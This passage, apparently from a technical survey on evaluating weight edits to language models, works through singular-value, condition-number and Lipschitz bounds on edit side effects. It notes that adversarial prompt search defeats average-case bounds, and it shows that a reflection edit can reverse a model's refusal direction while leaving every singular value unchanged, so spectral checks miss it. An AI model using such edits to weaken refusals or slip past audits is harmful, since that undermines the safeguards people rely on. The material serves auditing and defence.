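A larger sample doesn't solve the problem of adversarial prompts. The average and Markov's inequality apply to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the sample, but an attacker chooses the prompt. Someone who knows $a$ can search for text whose keys make $|a^{\top}k|$ as large as possible, and the search can succeed however rare such text is in Wikipedia. Only the worst-case bound holds against this search without further assumptions. An evaluator can run the same search before release, but failing to find a bad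 prompt doesn't prove that none exists.

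## Using singular values to judge an edit

Unlike the calculations so far, which needed both the edit and a set of keys, a test proposed by Ma and colleagues needs no keys. They track the condition number of the edited matrix, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest non-zero one, and argue that its growth ruins a model's general abilities after many edits. Their argument builds on classical perturbation bounds for singular values and singular directions.

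### How far the singular values can move

Adding $\Delta W$ to $W$ moves no singular value by more than the spectral norm of $\Delta W$:

$$|\sigma_i(W+\Delta W) - \sigma_i(W)| \le \|\Delta W\|_2 \quad \text{for every } i$$

Weyl's inequality compares the $i$-th largest singular value before the edit with the $i$-th largest after it. It holds for any two matrices of the same shape, so the edit doesn't have to be small.

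Suppose $W$ is diagonal with entries 5, 4 and 3, and the edit adds 10 to the last entry. The singular values go from 5, 4 and 3 to 13, 5 and 4. They move by 8, 1 and 1, all within the limit of 10.

That edit has rank one, which restricts the outcome further. Barbarino and Noferini (2020), in *The limit empirical spectral distribution of Gaussian monic complex matrix polynomials*, give the interlacing inequalities for an edit of rank at most $r$:

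$$\sigma_{i+r}(W+\Delta W) \le \sigma_i(W), \qquad \sigma_{i+r}(W) \le \sigma_i(W+\Delta W)$$

The inequalities cover square matrices, but padding a rectangular matrix with rows or columns of zeros makes it square and adds only zeros to its list of singular values. Setting $i=1$ in the first inequality shows that at most $r$ singular values can exceed the old maximum. In the example, only the 13 exceeds 5, and that would hold even if the edit had added a million instead of 10. The second inequality shows that at most $r$ can fall below the old minimum.

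In LLaMA-2 7B, the edited matrix has 4,096 singular values. Two hundred ROME edits add up to a matrix of rank at most 200, so at least 3,896 of the singular values stay at or below the old maximum, even if the edits badly damage the model. For a full-rank MEMIT batch, interlacing allows every singular value to rise.

### How far the singular directions can turn

Singular values carry no information about which inputs a matrix stretches, or where it sends them. For the directions, the classical results are the Davis–Kahan theorem, which covers symmetric matrices, and Wedin's extension to all matrices. O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2013), in *Random perturbation of low rank matrices*, give a convenient form. If $b_1$ and $b_1'$ are the top input directions before and after the edit, then

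$$\sin\angle(b_1, b_1') \le \frac{2\,\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_1 - \sigma_2}$$

The denominator of the bound is the spectral gap. With singular values 10 and 4 and an edit of norm 0.3, the sine is at most 0.1, so the direction turns by less than six degrees. If the singular values are 10 and 9.98, the bound is 30, which gives no information because a sine never exceeds 1.

The bound is not just being pessimistic about small gaps. O'Rourke and colleagues give this example:

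$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\varepsilon & 0\\ 0 & 1-\varepsilon\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -\varepsilon & \varepsilon\\ \varepsilon & \varepsilon\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W+\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \varepsilon\\ \varepsilon & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The top singular direction turns by 45 degrees, from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The singular values are $1+\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ both before and after the edit, so comparing them would not reveal it. The edit has norm $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it moves the output for a key of length one by at most about 0.0014. A singular direction can therefore turn a long way without causing a large side effect.

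Groups of directions are more stable than single ones. The same bound holds for the space spanned by the first $j$ directions, with $\sigma_j - \sigma_{j+1}$ as the gap. Directions with similar singular values can mix with each other while the space they span hardly moves, provided the other singular values are well away from theirs. When two singular values nearly coincide, a tiny edit can replace both components with mixtures of the two. It is therefore safer to interpret the pair together in work such as *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), which treats each singular component as a distinct input–output mapping.

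For most single directions in a real weight matrix, the bound is useless. Even if the largest singular value in LLaMA-2 7B's matrix were 100, its 4,096 singular values would be about 0.024 apart on average. Ten ROME edits in Ma and colleagues' experiments added up to a matrix of norm 7.25, which gives a bound of around 590 at that spacing. The few largest singular values may be far enough apart for the bound to be informative, and an evaluator can check that with one SVD.

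Random perturbations do much less than the bound allows. O'Rourke and colleagues added random entries of plus or minus one to a simulated 400 by 400 matrix of rank 2 with a gap of 8. The classical bound gives no information in this case, yet the sine was at most 0.2 with high probability. Counting on this for edits would be risky, because an editor deliberately chooses an edit's input and output directions.

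The Davis–Kahan theorem also applies to the key covariance $C$, which is symmetric, and so to AlphaEdit's projector. A different sample of text gives a slightly different $C$, and the difference is the perturbation. A fixed cut-off such as 0.02 does not ensure a gap between the eigenvalues on either side of it. If many eigenvalues lie close to the cut-off, there is no gap, and the two samples can produce noticeably different projectors.

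*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a sharper version of the theorem, which replaces the norm of the whole perturbation with the size of its effect on the directions in question. Even a large perturbation gives a small bound if it barely acts on those directions and the gap is large enough.

### The condition-number argument

Ma and colleagues start from a pair that the matrix stores, $Wk = v$. After the edit, the matrix $\tilde W = W + \Delta W$ generally returns something other than $v$ for $k$. They ask how far the key would have to move for the edited matrix to return the old value, which means finding $\Delta k$ such that

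$$\tilde W(k + \Delta k) = v$$

To get a single answer, they set $k = W^{\dagger}v$ and $k+\Delta k = \tilde W^{\dagger}v$, where $W^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W$. For any value that $W$ can produce, the pseudo-inverse gives the shortest key that produces it.

Their theorem has three terms, but the last one vanishes for the matrices they edit, which have full rank and more columns than rows. What remains is

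$$\frac{\|\Delta k\|}{\|k\|} \le \hat\kappa\,\frac{\|E_{11}\|_2}{\|W\|_2} + \Psi\!\left(\hat\kappa\,\frac{\|E_{12}\|_2}{\|W\|_2}\right), \qquad \Psi(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{1+x^2}}$$

The theorem splits the edit in two. $E_{11}$ is its action on the row space of $W$, meaning the input directions that $W$ responds to. $E_{12}$ is its action on the null space, the input directions that $W$ sends to zero. The factor $\hat\kappa$ is $\|W\|_2\,\|\tilde W_{11}^{-1}\|_2$, where $\tilde W_{11}$ is the edited matrix restricted to the old row space. A second theorem relates this factor to the ordinary condition number $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$:

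$$\hat\kappa \le \frac{\kappa}{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 - \kappa\,\frac{\|E_{11}\|_2}{\|W\|_2} > 0$$

Ma and colleagues conclude that a larger condition number raises the upper bound on how far the key moves.

The first theorem assumes that the edit is an acute perturbation. Bounds on pseudo-inverses need some such assumption because a pseudo-inverse can jump when the rank changes. For example, if the 0 in the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0 is replaced with 0.001, the matching entry of the pseudo-inverse goes from 0 to 1,000. A version of the bound due to Stewart, reproduced in *Provable learning of Noisy-or Networks* (2016), requires both matrices to have the same rank. Acuteness is a slightly stronger condition. For a full-rank matrix with more columns than rows, it means that $\tilde W_{11}$ is invertible.

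For a rank-one edit $\Delta W = ra^{\top}$, this condition reduces to $a^{\top}W^{\dagger}r \ne -1$, which almost every edit satisfies. An exception is the edit that weakens refusals by removing a direction $u$ from the matrix's output. This edit has $r = -u$ and $a = W^{\top}u$, so $a^{\top}W^{\dagger}r = -1$ and the theorem does not apply.

The second theorem needs a stronger condition. Since $\kappa/\|W\|_2 = 1/\sigma_{\min}$, requiring $\gamma > 0$ means that $\|E_{11}\|_2$ must be less than the smallest singular value of $W$. Ma and colleagues checked that their edits were much smaller than $\|W\|_2$, the largest singular value. If the condition number is 100, an edit whose norm is 1% of $\|W\|_2$ can be too big.

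They then measured the condition number while editing LLaMA-2 7B, adding CounterFact facts one after another. They used ROME, MEMIT and MEND. MEND uses a separately trained network to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a weight update. MEND and MEMIT change several matrices, so Ma and colleagues measured one chosen at random.

The condition number rose quickly under all three methods. The axes of their plots go up to 200 for ROME over 200 edits, 250 for MEND over 50 edits, and 600 for MEMIT over 180 edits. In each case the largest singular value kept growing, while the smallest stayed "basically unchanged". They infer that the 201st ROME edit is likely to perturb the model much more than the first.

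### The largest singular value cancels out

That inference doesn't follow from the theorem. The condition number enters the bound only as $\hat\kappa/\|W\|_2$, and $\hat\kappa$ contains $\|W\|_2$ as a factor, so the largest singular value cancels. Suppose for simplicity that the edit acts only on the row space. Putting the two theorems together then gives

$$\frac{\|\Delta k\|}{\|k\|} \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_{\min} - \|\Delta W\|_2}$$

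With $\sigma_{\min} = 0.5$ and an edit of norm 0.05, the bound is about 11%, whether the largest singular value is 10 (condition number 20) or 1,000 (condition number 2,000).

The measured rise came from the largest singular value, which cancels out of the bound. The smallest singular value does affect the bound, but it hardly changed, so by the theorem a 201st edit of the same size as the first has about the same bound.

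The bound grows if later edits are larger. This can easily happen, since in the norm-anchor paper the values that the editor solves for grew along with the edited matrix. If edits grow in proportion to $\|W\|_2$, so that $\|\Delta W\|_2/\|W\|_2$ stays constant, the bound rises with the condition number. The change in the bound still comes from the size of the edits, which an evaluator can measure directly.

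### Same edit, different condition numbers

A bigger difficulty is that the theorem bounds the wrong quantity. It bounds how much the key would have to change to restore the old value. When the edited model runs on a prompt, the key in the lowest edited layer is unchanged, and the output changes by $\Delta W k$, which does not contain $W$.

Take two matrices with the same largest singular value and apply the same edit to both:

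$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0.05 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = (1,1)$$

| | $W = \operatorname{diag}(10,\,5)$ | $W = \operatorname{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Condition number | 2 | 100 |
| Output before the edit | (10, 5) | (10, 0.1) |
| Output after the edit | (10, 5.05) | (10, 0.15) |
| Change in the output | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Shift in the key that would restore the old output | 0.01 | 0.5 |

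The condition numbers differ by a factor of 50, and so do the key shifts. The output changes by 0.05 in both cases.

The model adds the layer's output to the hidden state, so the edit shifts what the next layer receives by 0.05 in both cases. With the second matrix, this shift increased the second entry of the output by half. Someone could defend the condition number by arguing that this relative change matters more, but the next layer still receives a shift of the same size.

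There is a true statement about relative change. If $k$ lies in the row space of $W$, then $\|Wk\|$ is at least $\sigma_{\min}\|k\|$, and

$$\frac{\|\Delta W k\|}{\|Wk\|} \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_{\min}} = \kappa\,\frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\|W\|_2}$$

The condition number appears here, but the largest singular value again cancels. The bound also fails for keys outside the row space of $W$, for which $Wk$ can be tiny or zero even when $k$ is long.

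An edit can also raise the condition number enormously with hardly any effect on the outputs, so poor conditioning does not in itself damage a model. Suppose the singular values of $W$ run from 20 down to 0.1, which gives a condition number of 200. A rank-one edit can shrink the smallest to 0.0001, raising the condition number to 200,000, without moving the output for any key of length one by more than 0.1.

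The condition number of $W$ matters when solving $Wk = v$ for an unknown $k$. Editing methods do solve linear systems, but the matrices they invert are built from the keys, such as $C$ or $\lambda C + K_1K_1^{\top}$, and the condition number of $W$ doesn't appear in those formulas. If the inverted matrices are poorly conditioned, the computed edit can be inaccurate.

### Most of a key can lie outside the theorem

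The assumption $k = W^{\dagger}v$ causes a separate problem. $W$ has fewer rows than columns, which Ma and colleagues use to argue that some key will always restore the old value. The same fact also means that many keys produce the same value, and $W^{\dagger}v$ is only the shortest of them. The key that the model computes equals $W^{\dagger}v$ only if it has no component in the null space of $W$.

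In LLaMA3-8B, that null space has at least 10,240 dimensions, because the matrix maps 14,336 inputs to 4,096 outputs. A key pointing in a random direction would have, on average, only 29% of its squared length in the row space. Real keys are not random, and training may well have aligned them with the row space. The theorem does not guarantee this, but an evaluator can check whether $\|W^{\dagger}Wk\|$ is close to $\|k\|$ on a sample of keys.

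The unedited matrix ignores the component of a key in its null space, but the edited matrix may not. A matrix with one row is enough to show this:

$$W = (1,\ 0), \qquad k = (1,\ 10), \qquad \Delta W = (0,\ 0.1)$$

The output is 1 before the edit and $1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2$ after it. The shortest key that gives an output of 1 is $(1, 0)$ before the edit and about $(0.990, 0.099)$ after it. The distance between these two keys is 0.0995, which exactly equals the theorem's bound. The theorem correctly limits the movement of the shortest key to about 10%, but the edit doubles the output for the real key. The condition number is 1 both before and after the edit.

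The argument can be repaired to use real keys. If the edited matrix has full rank, the smallest shift that makes it return the old value for $k$ has length $\|\tilde W^{\dagger}\Delta W k\|$, and

$$\frac{\|\Delta W k\|}{\sigma_{\max}(\tilde W)} \le \|\tilde W^{\dagger}\Delta W k\| \le \frac{\|\Delta W k\|}{\sigma_{\min}(\tilde W)}$$

The key shift is the change in the layer's output, converted back into a distance between keys. Evaluating the bound on this shift requires $\Delta W k$, which already gives the change in the layer's output. A larger $\sigma_{\max}$ reduces the lower limit and does not change the upper limit. If the growth of $\sigma_{\max}$ were the problem, one would expect the limits to rise.

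The exact form of AlphaEdit's guarantee holds for every $W$, well-conditioned or not, because its derivation in *MuEdit* (2026) uses only the fact that the edit sends the protected keys to zero.

### Why the condition number rose along with the damage

In experiments, Ma and colleagues plotted the condition number of LLaMA-2 7B's edited matrix against the model's scores on four general tasks. The scores often fell rapidly when the condition number rose steeply. Their method PRUNE, which shrinks the largest singular values of the accumulated update, lowered the condition number under MEMIT and preserved much of the models' general abilities.

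Neither result shows that the condition number itself causes the damage. Each further edit adds to the total change in the weights, which can both raise the largest singular value and change the outputs for ordinary keys. The two curves would then move together even if neither quantity affected the other. PRUNE doesn't separate these explanations, because shrinking the large singular values of the accumulated update also makes the update itself smaller, which reduces the worst-case change in the output.

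A better test would change the condition number while keeping the outputs for ordinary keys almost fixed. The edit described above, which shrinks the smallest singular value, does this. If a model kept its abilities after such an edit, as we would expect from the algebra, conditioning could not be the cause of collapse.

In their paper on sequential locate-then-edit, Liu and colleagues object that the analysis treats one edit at a time and does not describe how the matrix changes over a sequence of edits. They also found that restraints like PRUNE, added to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits, postponed collapse by only a few hundred edits. This fits the idea that such restraints slow the growth of the total change without removing its cause.

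The condition number can still serve as a warning sign. If the largest singular value has gone from 20 to 80, Weyl's inequality implies that the total change has a spectral norm of at least 60. The output for some key of length one has therefore moved by at least 60, three times the length of the longest output the old matrix could produce for such a key. Interlacing also implies that if seven singular values now exceed the old maximum, the total change has rank at least seven. These numbers are a reason to investigate but don't measure side effects, because it is still unknown whether ordinary text produces keys near the affected directions.

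Someone who has both the original and the edited matrix can skip this inference and compute $\|\Delta W\|_2$ and the average squared change $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^{\top})$. The singular values are more useful to someone who has only the edited model. A top singular value much larger than those of neighbouring layers might indicate heavy editing. It is probably a better indicator than the condition number, which is calculated by dividing by the smallest singular value and is therefore sensitive to changes that hardly affect any output.

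A steady condition number is no evidence that an edit was harmless. Doubling the edit that removes a direction $u$ reverses that direction instead:

$$\tilde W = (I - 2uu^{\top})\,W$$

Replacing $W$ with $(I - 2uu^{\top})W$, where $u$ is a unit vector, is a rank-one edit. It leaves every singular value of $W$ unchanged, and therefore the condition number too, because $I - 2uu^{\top}$ is a reflection and reflections preserve lengths. But if $u$ is a direction that the model uses to refuse requests, the edit reverses the sign of the layer's contribution to refusal.

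## Carrying the bound through to the model's output

An evaluator who has computed the shift $\Delta W k$ at the edited layer still doesn't know whether the model's answers will change. The shift alters the hidden state, so every later block receives a slightly different input. Attention in those blocks also carries the shift from earlier tokens to later ones, which is one way an edit aimed at "Louvre" can affect the end of "Obama was born in". Because the blocks are nonlinear, there is no exact formula for these effects like the one at the edited layer, so evaluators usually bound how much each block can magnify a change.

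### Lipschitz constants

A function $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz if

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le K\,\|x-y\| \quad\text{for all } x, y$$

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest $K$ for which this holds. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, collect the standard rules. A matrix has its spectral norm as its constant. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero, have constant 1. When one function follows another, the constant of the whole is at most the product of the two. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for plain feed-forward networks, so in practice people settle for upper limits.

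Let $G$ be such a limit for everything above the edited layer, up to the logits, which are the scores the model turns into next-token probabilities. The logits then move by at most $G$ times the change at the layer. *T3C* (2026), a paper on compressing networks, uses this step and extends it to several layers by replacing them one at a time and adding up the limits on the change from each replacement. The constants then also have to hold for the partly edited networks.

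The average from the layer-level calculation carries over too. For texts of $n$ tokens whose keys have covariance $C$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta z\|_F^2 \le G^2\, n\, \operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^{\top})$$

where $\Delta z$ holds the logit changes at all $n$ positions. Starting from the average change at the layer is better than starting from $\|\Delta W\|_2$. *QAM-W* (2026), on storing weights at lower precision, makes the same choice: the error that propagates is the one weighted by the activations, and a bound taken directly from the size of $\Delta W$ would be too loose to use. The difficulty is finding a $G$ that is both valid and small.

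### The lemma for feed-forward networks

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, solved the problem for a simple architecture. Their network has $d$ layers, each a matrix $W_i$, with ReLU between them and no bias terms. Inputs have length at most $B$. If every change satisfies $\|\Delta W_i\|_2 \le \|W_i\|_2/d$, then the output moves by at most

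$$e\,B\left(\prod_{i=1}^{d}\|W_i\|_2\right)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\|\Delta W_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}$$

The proof follows the error upwards. Let $E_i$ be the error in the output of layer $i$, and $f^i(x)$ the original output there. Then

$$E_{i+1} \le \left(\|W_{i+1}\|_2+\|\Delta W_{i+1}\|_2\right)E_i + \|\Delta W_{i+1}\|_2\,\|f^i(x)\|$$

The next layer magnifies the error that reaches it, and its own edit adds more. The factor $e$ accounts for the edited layers magnifying more than the originals did. Each can magnify by up to $1+1/d$ times as much, so all $d$ layers together can magnify by up to $(1+1/d)^d$ times as much, which is always less than $e \approx 2.72$.

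An edit to a single layer $j$ needs neither this factor nor the condition on size. The layers above $j$ are unchanged, so the output moves by at most

$$\|\Delta W_j k\|\prod_{i>j}\|W_i\|_2$$

For a network with ten layers of spectral norm 2, inputs of length at most 1, and an edit of norm 0.02 to layer 5, the lemma bounds the change in the output by 27.8. Dropping the unnecessary factor of $e$ lowers the bound to 10.2. If the evaluator also checks that the key reaching layer 5 has length 1, the edit changes that layer's output by at most 0.02, and the bound falls to $0.02 \times 2^5 = 0.64$. Most of the improvement comes from measuring the key's length instead of bounding it through the lower layers. Nobody can measure the effect of the upper layers for all inputs, so the product of their norms stays in the bound.

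### What a transformer breaks

Neyshabur and colleagues' lemma doesn't cover attention. Standard dot-product attention computes inner products between each token and the others, uses the softmax function to turn them into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the tokens' values. Kim and colleagues proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant.

A case with three tokens, each a single number, shows why. Let the tokens be $0$, $s$ and $-s$, with all the attention weights set to 1. The token at 0 has inner product zero with everything, so it attends equally to all three and outputs their mean, 0. If it moves slightly above 0, its attention shifts towards $s$, and the output follows at the rate

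$$\frac{2s^2+1}{3}$$

The rate is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$, and 6,667 for $s = 100$. It contains the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit.

Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are confined to a ball of fixed radius, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews several formulas for it. These bounds grow with the norm of the input vectors and the number of tokens, so a bound for short prompts doesn't automatically cover long ones. Most current language models normalise the hidden state just before attention, which keeps its inputs bounded.

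Normalisation brings a problem of its own, however. The common version divides $h$ by the root mean square of its entries, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ added under the root:

$$\gamma(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(h^2)+\varepsilon}}$$

If the entries of $h$ have root mean square 10, this step shrinks small changes about tenfold. But near $h = 0$ it magnifies them by $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or about 316 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. A model with 32 blocks has 64 of these steps, so a bound that holds for all inputs would include a factor of about $10^{160}$, even if everything else in each step had constant 1. Real hidden states are presumably never close to zero, but a bound that relies on this has to assume it or prove it.

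A residual step, which computes $h + f(h)$, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1 + L$, where $L$ is the constant of $f$, because a change in $h$ affects both terms. *LipsFormer* (2023), a vision transformer designed to be Lipschitz, scales each $f$ by a factor $\alpha$ and bounds the network by the product of all the terms $1+\alpha L$. If $\alpha$ is one over the number of steps, the product stays below $e^{\kappa}$ at any depth, where $\kappa$ is the largest $L$. Ordinary language models have $\alpha = 1$, so this depth-independent bound does not apply to them.

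### Why the product is usually vacuous

Suppose an edit changes the hidden state by 0.5, and 24 blocks lie above it.

| Constant per block | Growth over 24 blocks | Limit on the final change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.1 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | 16,800 | 8,400 |
| 2 | 16.8 million | 8.4 million |

A constant of 1.05 would give a useful guarantee, because attention and the MLP together would add at most 5% to the size of any incoming change. But a block that only doubled its input would have a constant of 2, and nothing in ordinary training keeps the constants near 1.

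The product is also pessimistic, because it assumes that the change arrives at each block in exactly the direction that the block stretches most. Take a network that alternates between two matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

A 24-layer linear network can have layers that each have spectral norm 2, with each consecutive pair multiplying to the identity. Multiplying the norms gives a bound of about 16.8 million on how much the network can amplify a change to its input, but the network actually leaves every such change the same size and in the same direction.

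The perturbation from an edit may typically grow more than random noise would, because every affected key moves along the same $r$, and the search for the target value picked $r$ because the later layers respond strongly to it. The actual growth probably lies somewhere between that of random noise and the worst case, and the product doesn't help to locate it.

The last normalisation limits the change in the final hidden state without requiring a product. It keeps the state's length to at most some $R$, so the states before and after the edit can't be more than $2R$ apart. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) uses this to bound the change in the final logits by $2\|W_{\text{head}}\|_2\,R$ per token, where $W_{\text{head}}$ is the matrix that produces them. In LLaMA3-8B the normalised state has length about 64 before a learned rescaling, so no edit can move it by more than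 about 128. A larger bound on that movement adds no information, because this limit already holds for every edit, including one that ruins the model.

### Looking for smaller constants

One option is to train a transformer so that its Lipschitz constant is small. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, capped the norms of the weight matrices throughout training. They also removed the normalisation layers, rescaled attention, and weighted the residual connections so that they average instead of adding. The table gives the results for models with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly on internet text.

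| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | 39.4% |
| Tightly capped | 10 | 21.2% |
| Loosely capped | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |

The model that matched the baseline thus has a bound of $10^{264}$, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The real growth is surely far smaller, since the largest activation in that model over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. On a small Shakespeare dataset, a three-layer model with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy, so how much accuracy conflicts with a small bound depends on the size of the task.

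The same experiments show how much the bound depends on training. Two image classifiers both reached about 45% accuracy, but one had a bound of 15.2 and the other had a bound of 7,618.8. Newhouse and colleagues also note that a network's sensitivity to changes in its early weights depends on how sensitive its later layers are to their inputs. $G$ expresses this dependence. A developer who expected to edit a model often could therefore make $G$ smaller during training, but someone who receives a finished model can't.

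The other option is to derive a tighter bound, which works for models that are already trained. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) tightens the local bound for attention by taking the attention weights into account, whereas earlier bounds used only the norms of the inputs and matrices. The sensitivity of the weights depends on the matrix $\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$, where $p$ lists one token's attention weights. Its norm is 1/2 when attention is split evenly between two tokens, $1/n$ when it is split evenly over all $n$, and zero when a single token gets all of it. The bound was tighter than earlier ones on several vision models, but it depends on the input's attention pattern, so a certificate has to cover every pattern the edit might produce.

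*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) weakens the dependence on depth. Earlier bounds of this kind contain a factor $C^L$ for $L$ layers. The paper's bound has a smaller exponent when the weight matrices have few large singular values, and the version based purely on rank has no such factor. This improvement doesn't carry over to low-rank edits. The paper bounds the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data, which depends on how many distinguishable networks a class contains. The factor by which the layers magnify a change enters that count only through its logarithm, but it applies in full to the effect of a particular edit.

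*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* comes closest to what an evaluator of edits needs, because it considers changes to the MLP output matrices, which factual editors change. Its tests start from a fixed text and a chosen limit on the size of the change. For models in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the tests also require the router's choices to have enough margin, since a tiny change could otherwise send a token to different sub-networks. According to the paper, large weights, long texts or depth can make the constants uninformative. It does not compute the numerical certificate for a trained model.

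### From logits to the chosen token

Suppose an edit moves no logit by more than $\delta$. The top token's logit falls by at most $\delta$ and any other token's rises by at most $\delta$, so the top token stays on top whenever its lead exceeds $2\delta$. Neyshabur and colleagues use the same argument to get from their lemma to classification errors.

The lead is the difference between the top two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the top token has probability 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3, the lead is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the first is guaranteed to stay the top token for $\delta$ below 0.35. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the lead is 2.89, and $\delta$ can be as large as 1.44.

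The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. Somasundaram and colleagues measure a change in the output by the largest change in the log odds between any two tokens, which ignores such common shifts. For a particular rival the exact condition is simple. Let $u_{\text{top}}$ and $u_{\text{rival}}$ be the two tokens' rows in the final matrix, and $\Delta h$ the change in the normalised final state. The rival overtakes only if

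$$(u_{\text{rival}} - u_{\text{top}})^{\top}\Delta h > \text{lead}$$

If the two rows are a distance 1 apart and $\Delta h$ has length at most 1.6, as in the first row of the growth table, any lead above 1.6 is safe. A lead of 1.6 means the top token is about five times as probable as the rival. If the limit on $\Delta h$ were 8,400, the lead would have to exceed 8,400, and no model produces a lead that large.

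Small leads are common enough to matter. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats, always choosing the top token. They did not edit the weights, so the runs differed only in rounding. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and the benchmark. In TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), the size of the lead distinguished steps where the token changed from steps where it didn't, but the error accumulated in the blocks did not. The median lead was about 0.00001 where the outputs diverged and 5.9 in matched cases where they agreed.

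A guarantee that an edit leaves every answer word for word the same would therefore be a stricter standard than the original model meets when its number format changes. It would also often be stricter than necessary. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, only 26.2% of the programs from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% had the same result when run. The margin condition can certify that the text is unchanged, but when the text does change, it can't distinguish a harmless rewording from a wrong answer.

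### From one token to a long answer

A small chance of change per token becomes a large one over an answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of changing, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one change in 1,000 tokens is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Keeping it below 1% requires a chance of about one in 100,000 per token.

Independence is doubtful here, and the conclusion without it depends on what the 0.1% means. If 0.1% is a limit on the chance of a change at each token, given that no earlier token has changed, then 63% is an upper limit even without independence. If it is only an average over many texts, the changes may cluster. For example, they might all fall in one answer out of a hundred, leaving 99% of answers unchanged. An evaluator should therefore count changed answers as well as changed tokens.

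The calculation covers only the first token that differs. After that, the two models are continuing different texts, so comparing their logits at the same position means little. Du and colleagues found that one change can affect much of the later text. Among 59 TinyLlama answers that diverged, 24 ended up with different lengths, and one pair differed by 236 tokens. On school mathematics problems, rounding alone changed whether Qwen2.5-3B's final answer was correct in 19% of cases.

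Chat systems usually sample tokens at random instead of always taking the top one, so for them it makes more sense to bound the KL divergence. If the logits at one position change by a vector $\Delta z$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \tfrac14\,\|\Delta z\|^2$$

*QAM-W* derives this inequality from a second-order expansion. The second derivative is at most 1/2 for every set of logits, so the inequality holds for changes of any size. The total divergence over an answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A divergence of 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens gives a total of 1, and by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any particular behaviour, such as a refusal, could then change by up to 71 percentage points.

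For this method to keep that limit at one percentage point over 1,000 tokens, $\|\Delta z\|$ must stay below about 0.0009 at every token. Du and colleagues measured rounding differences that were already around 0.026 for a single logit. A per-token bound will rarely be strong enough to cover long answers, which is one reason to test whole answers sampled from the edited model instead.

### The Jacobian: a better estimate without a guarantee

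The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden state at the edited layer. For a small change,

$$\Delta z \approx J\,\Delta W k$$

when the edit affects one token's state, and a sum of such terms when it affects several. This uses the directions in which the later blocks really do magnify changes for that prompt, and it lets their effects cancel. In the network of alternating matrices, $J$ is the identity and the estimate is exact, while the product of norms is wrong by a factor of 16.8 million.

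*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) found that small random changes to a model's weights act mainly through the logit shifts they cause. Its analysis is first-order, like the estimate above, but it covers random noise spread over the weights, which may be an easier case than an edit that concentrates its effect in one direction.

The linear estimate can be far too small. If the first token in the three-token example starts at 1 instead of 0, with $s = 10$, nearly all its attention is on the token at 10. Its output is then almost exactly 10, and the derivative is only about 0.009. For a shift of $-2$, the linear estimate is that the output will fall by 0.018, but the attention moves to the token at $-10$ and the output falls by 20. The derivative is correct at the starting point but doesn't reflect the switch in attention further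 along.

Turning the estimate into a guarantee would require a bound on the derivative at every point between the original state and the changed one. Such a bound is still a Lipschitz constant, but a local one that may be much smaller than the constant for all inputs.

Computing $J\,\Delta W k$ also has little practical advantage on a single prompt, because running the edited model takes about as much compute and gives the exact change in output. The Jacobian is more useful for comparing many candidate edits before applying any of them, or for finding which rival outputs an edit pushes upwards. Neither use reliably predicts an edit's effects on untested prompts.

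### A safety edit whose bound stops at the layer

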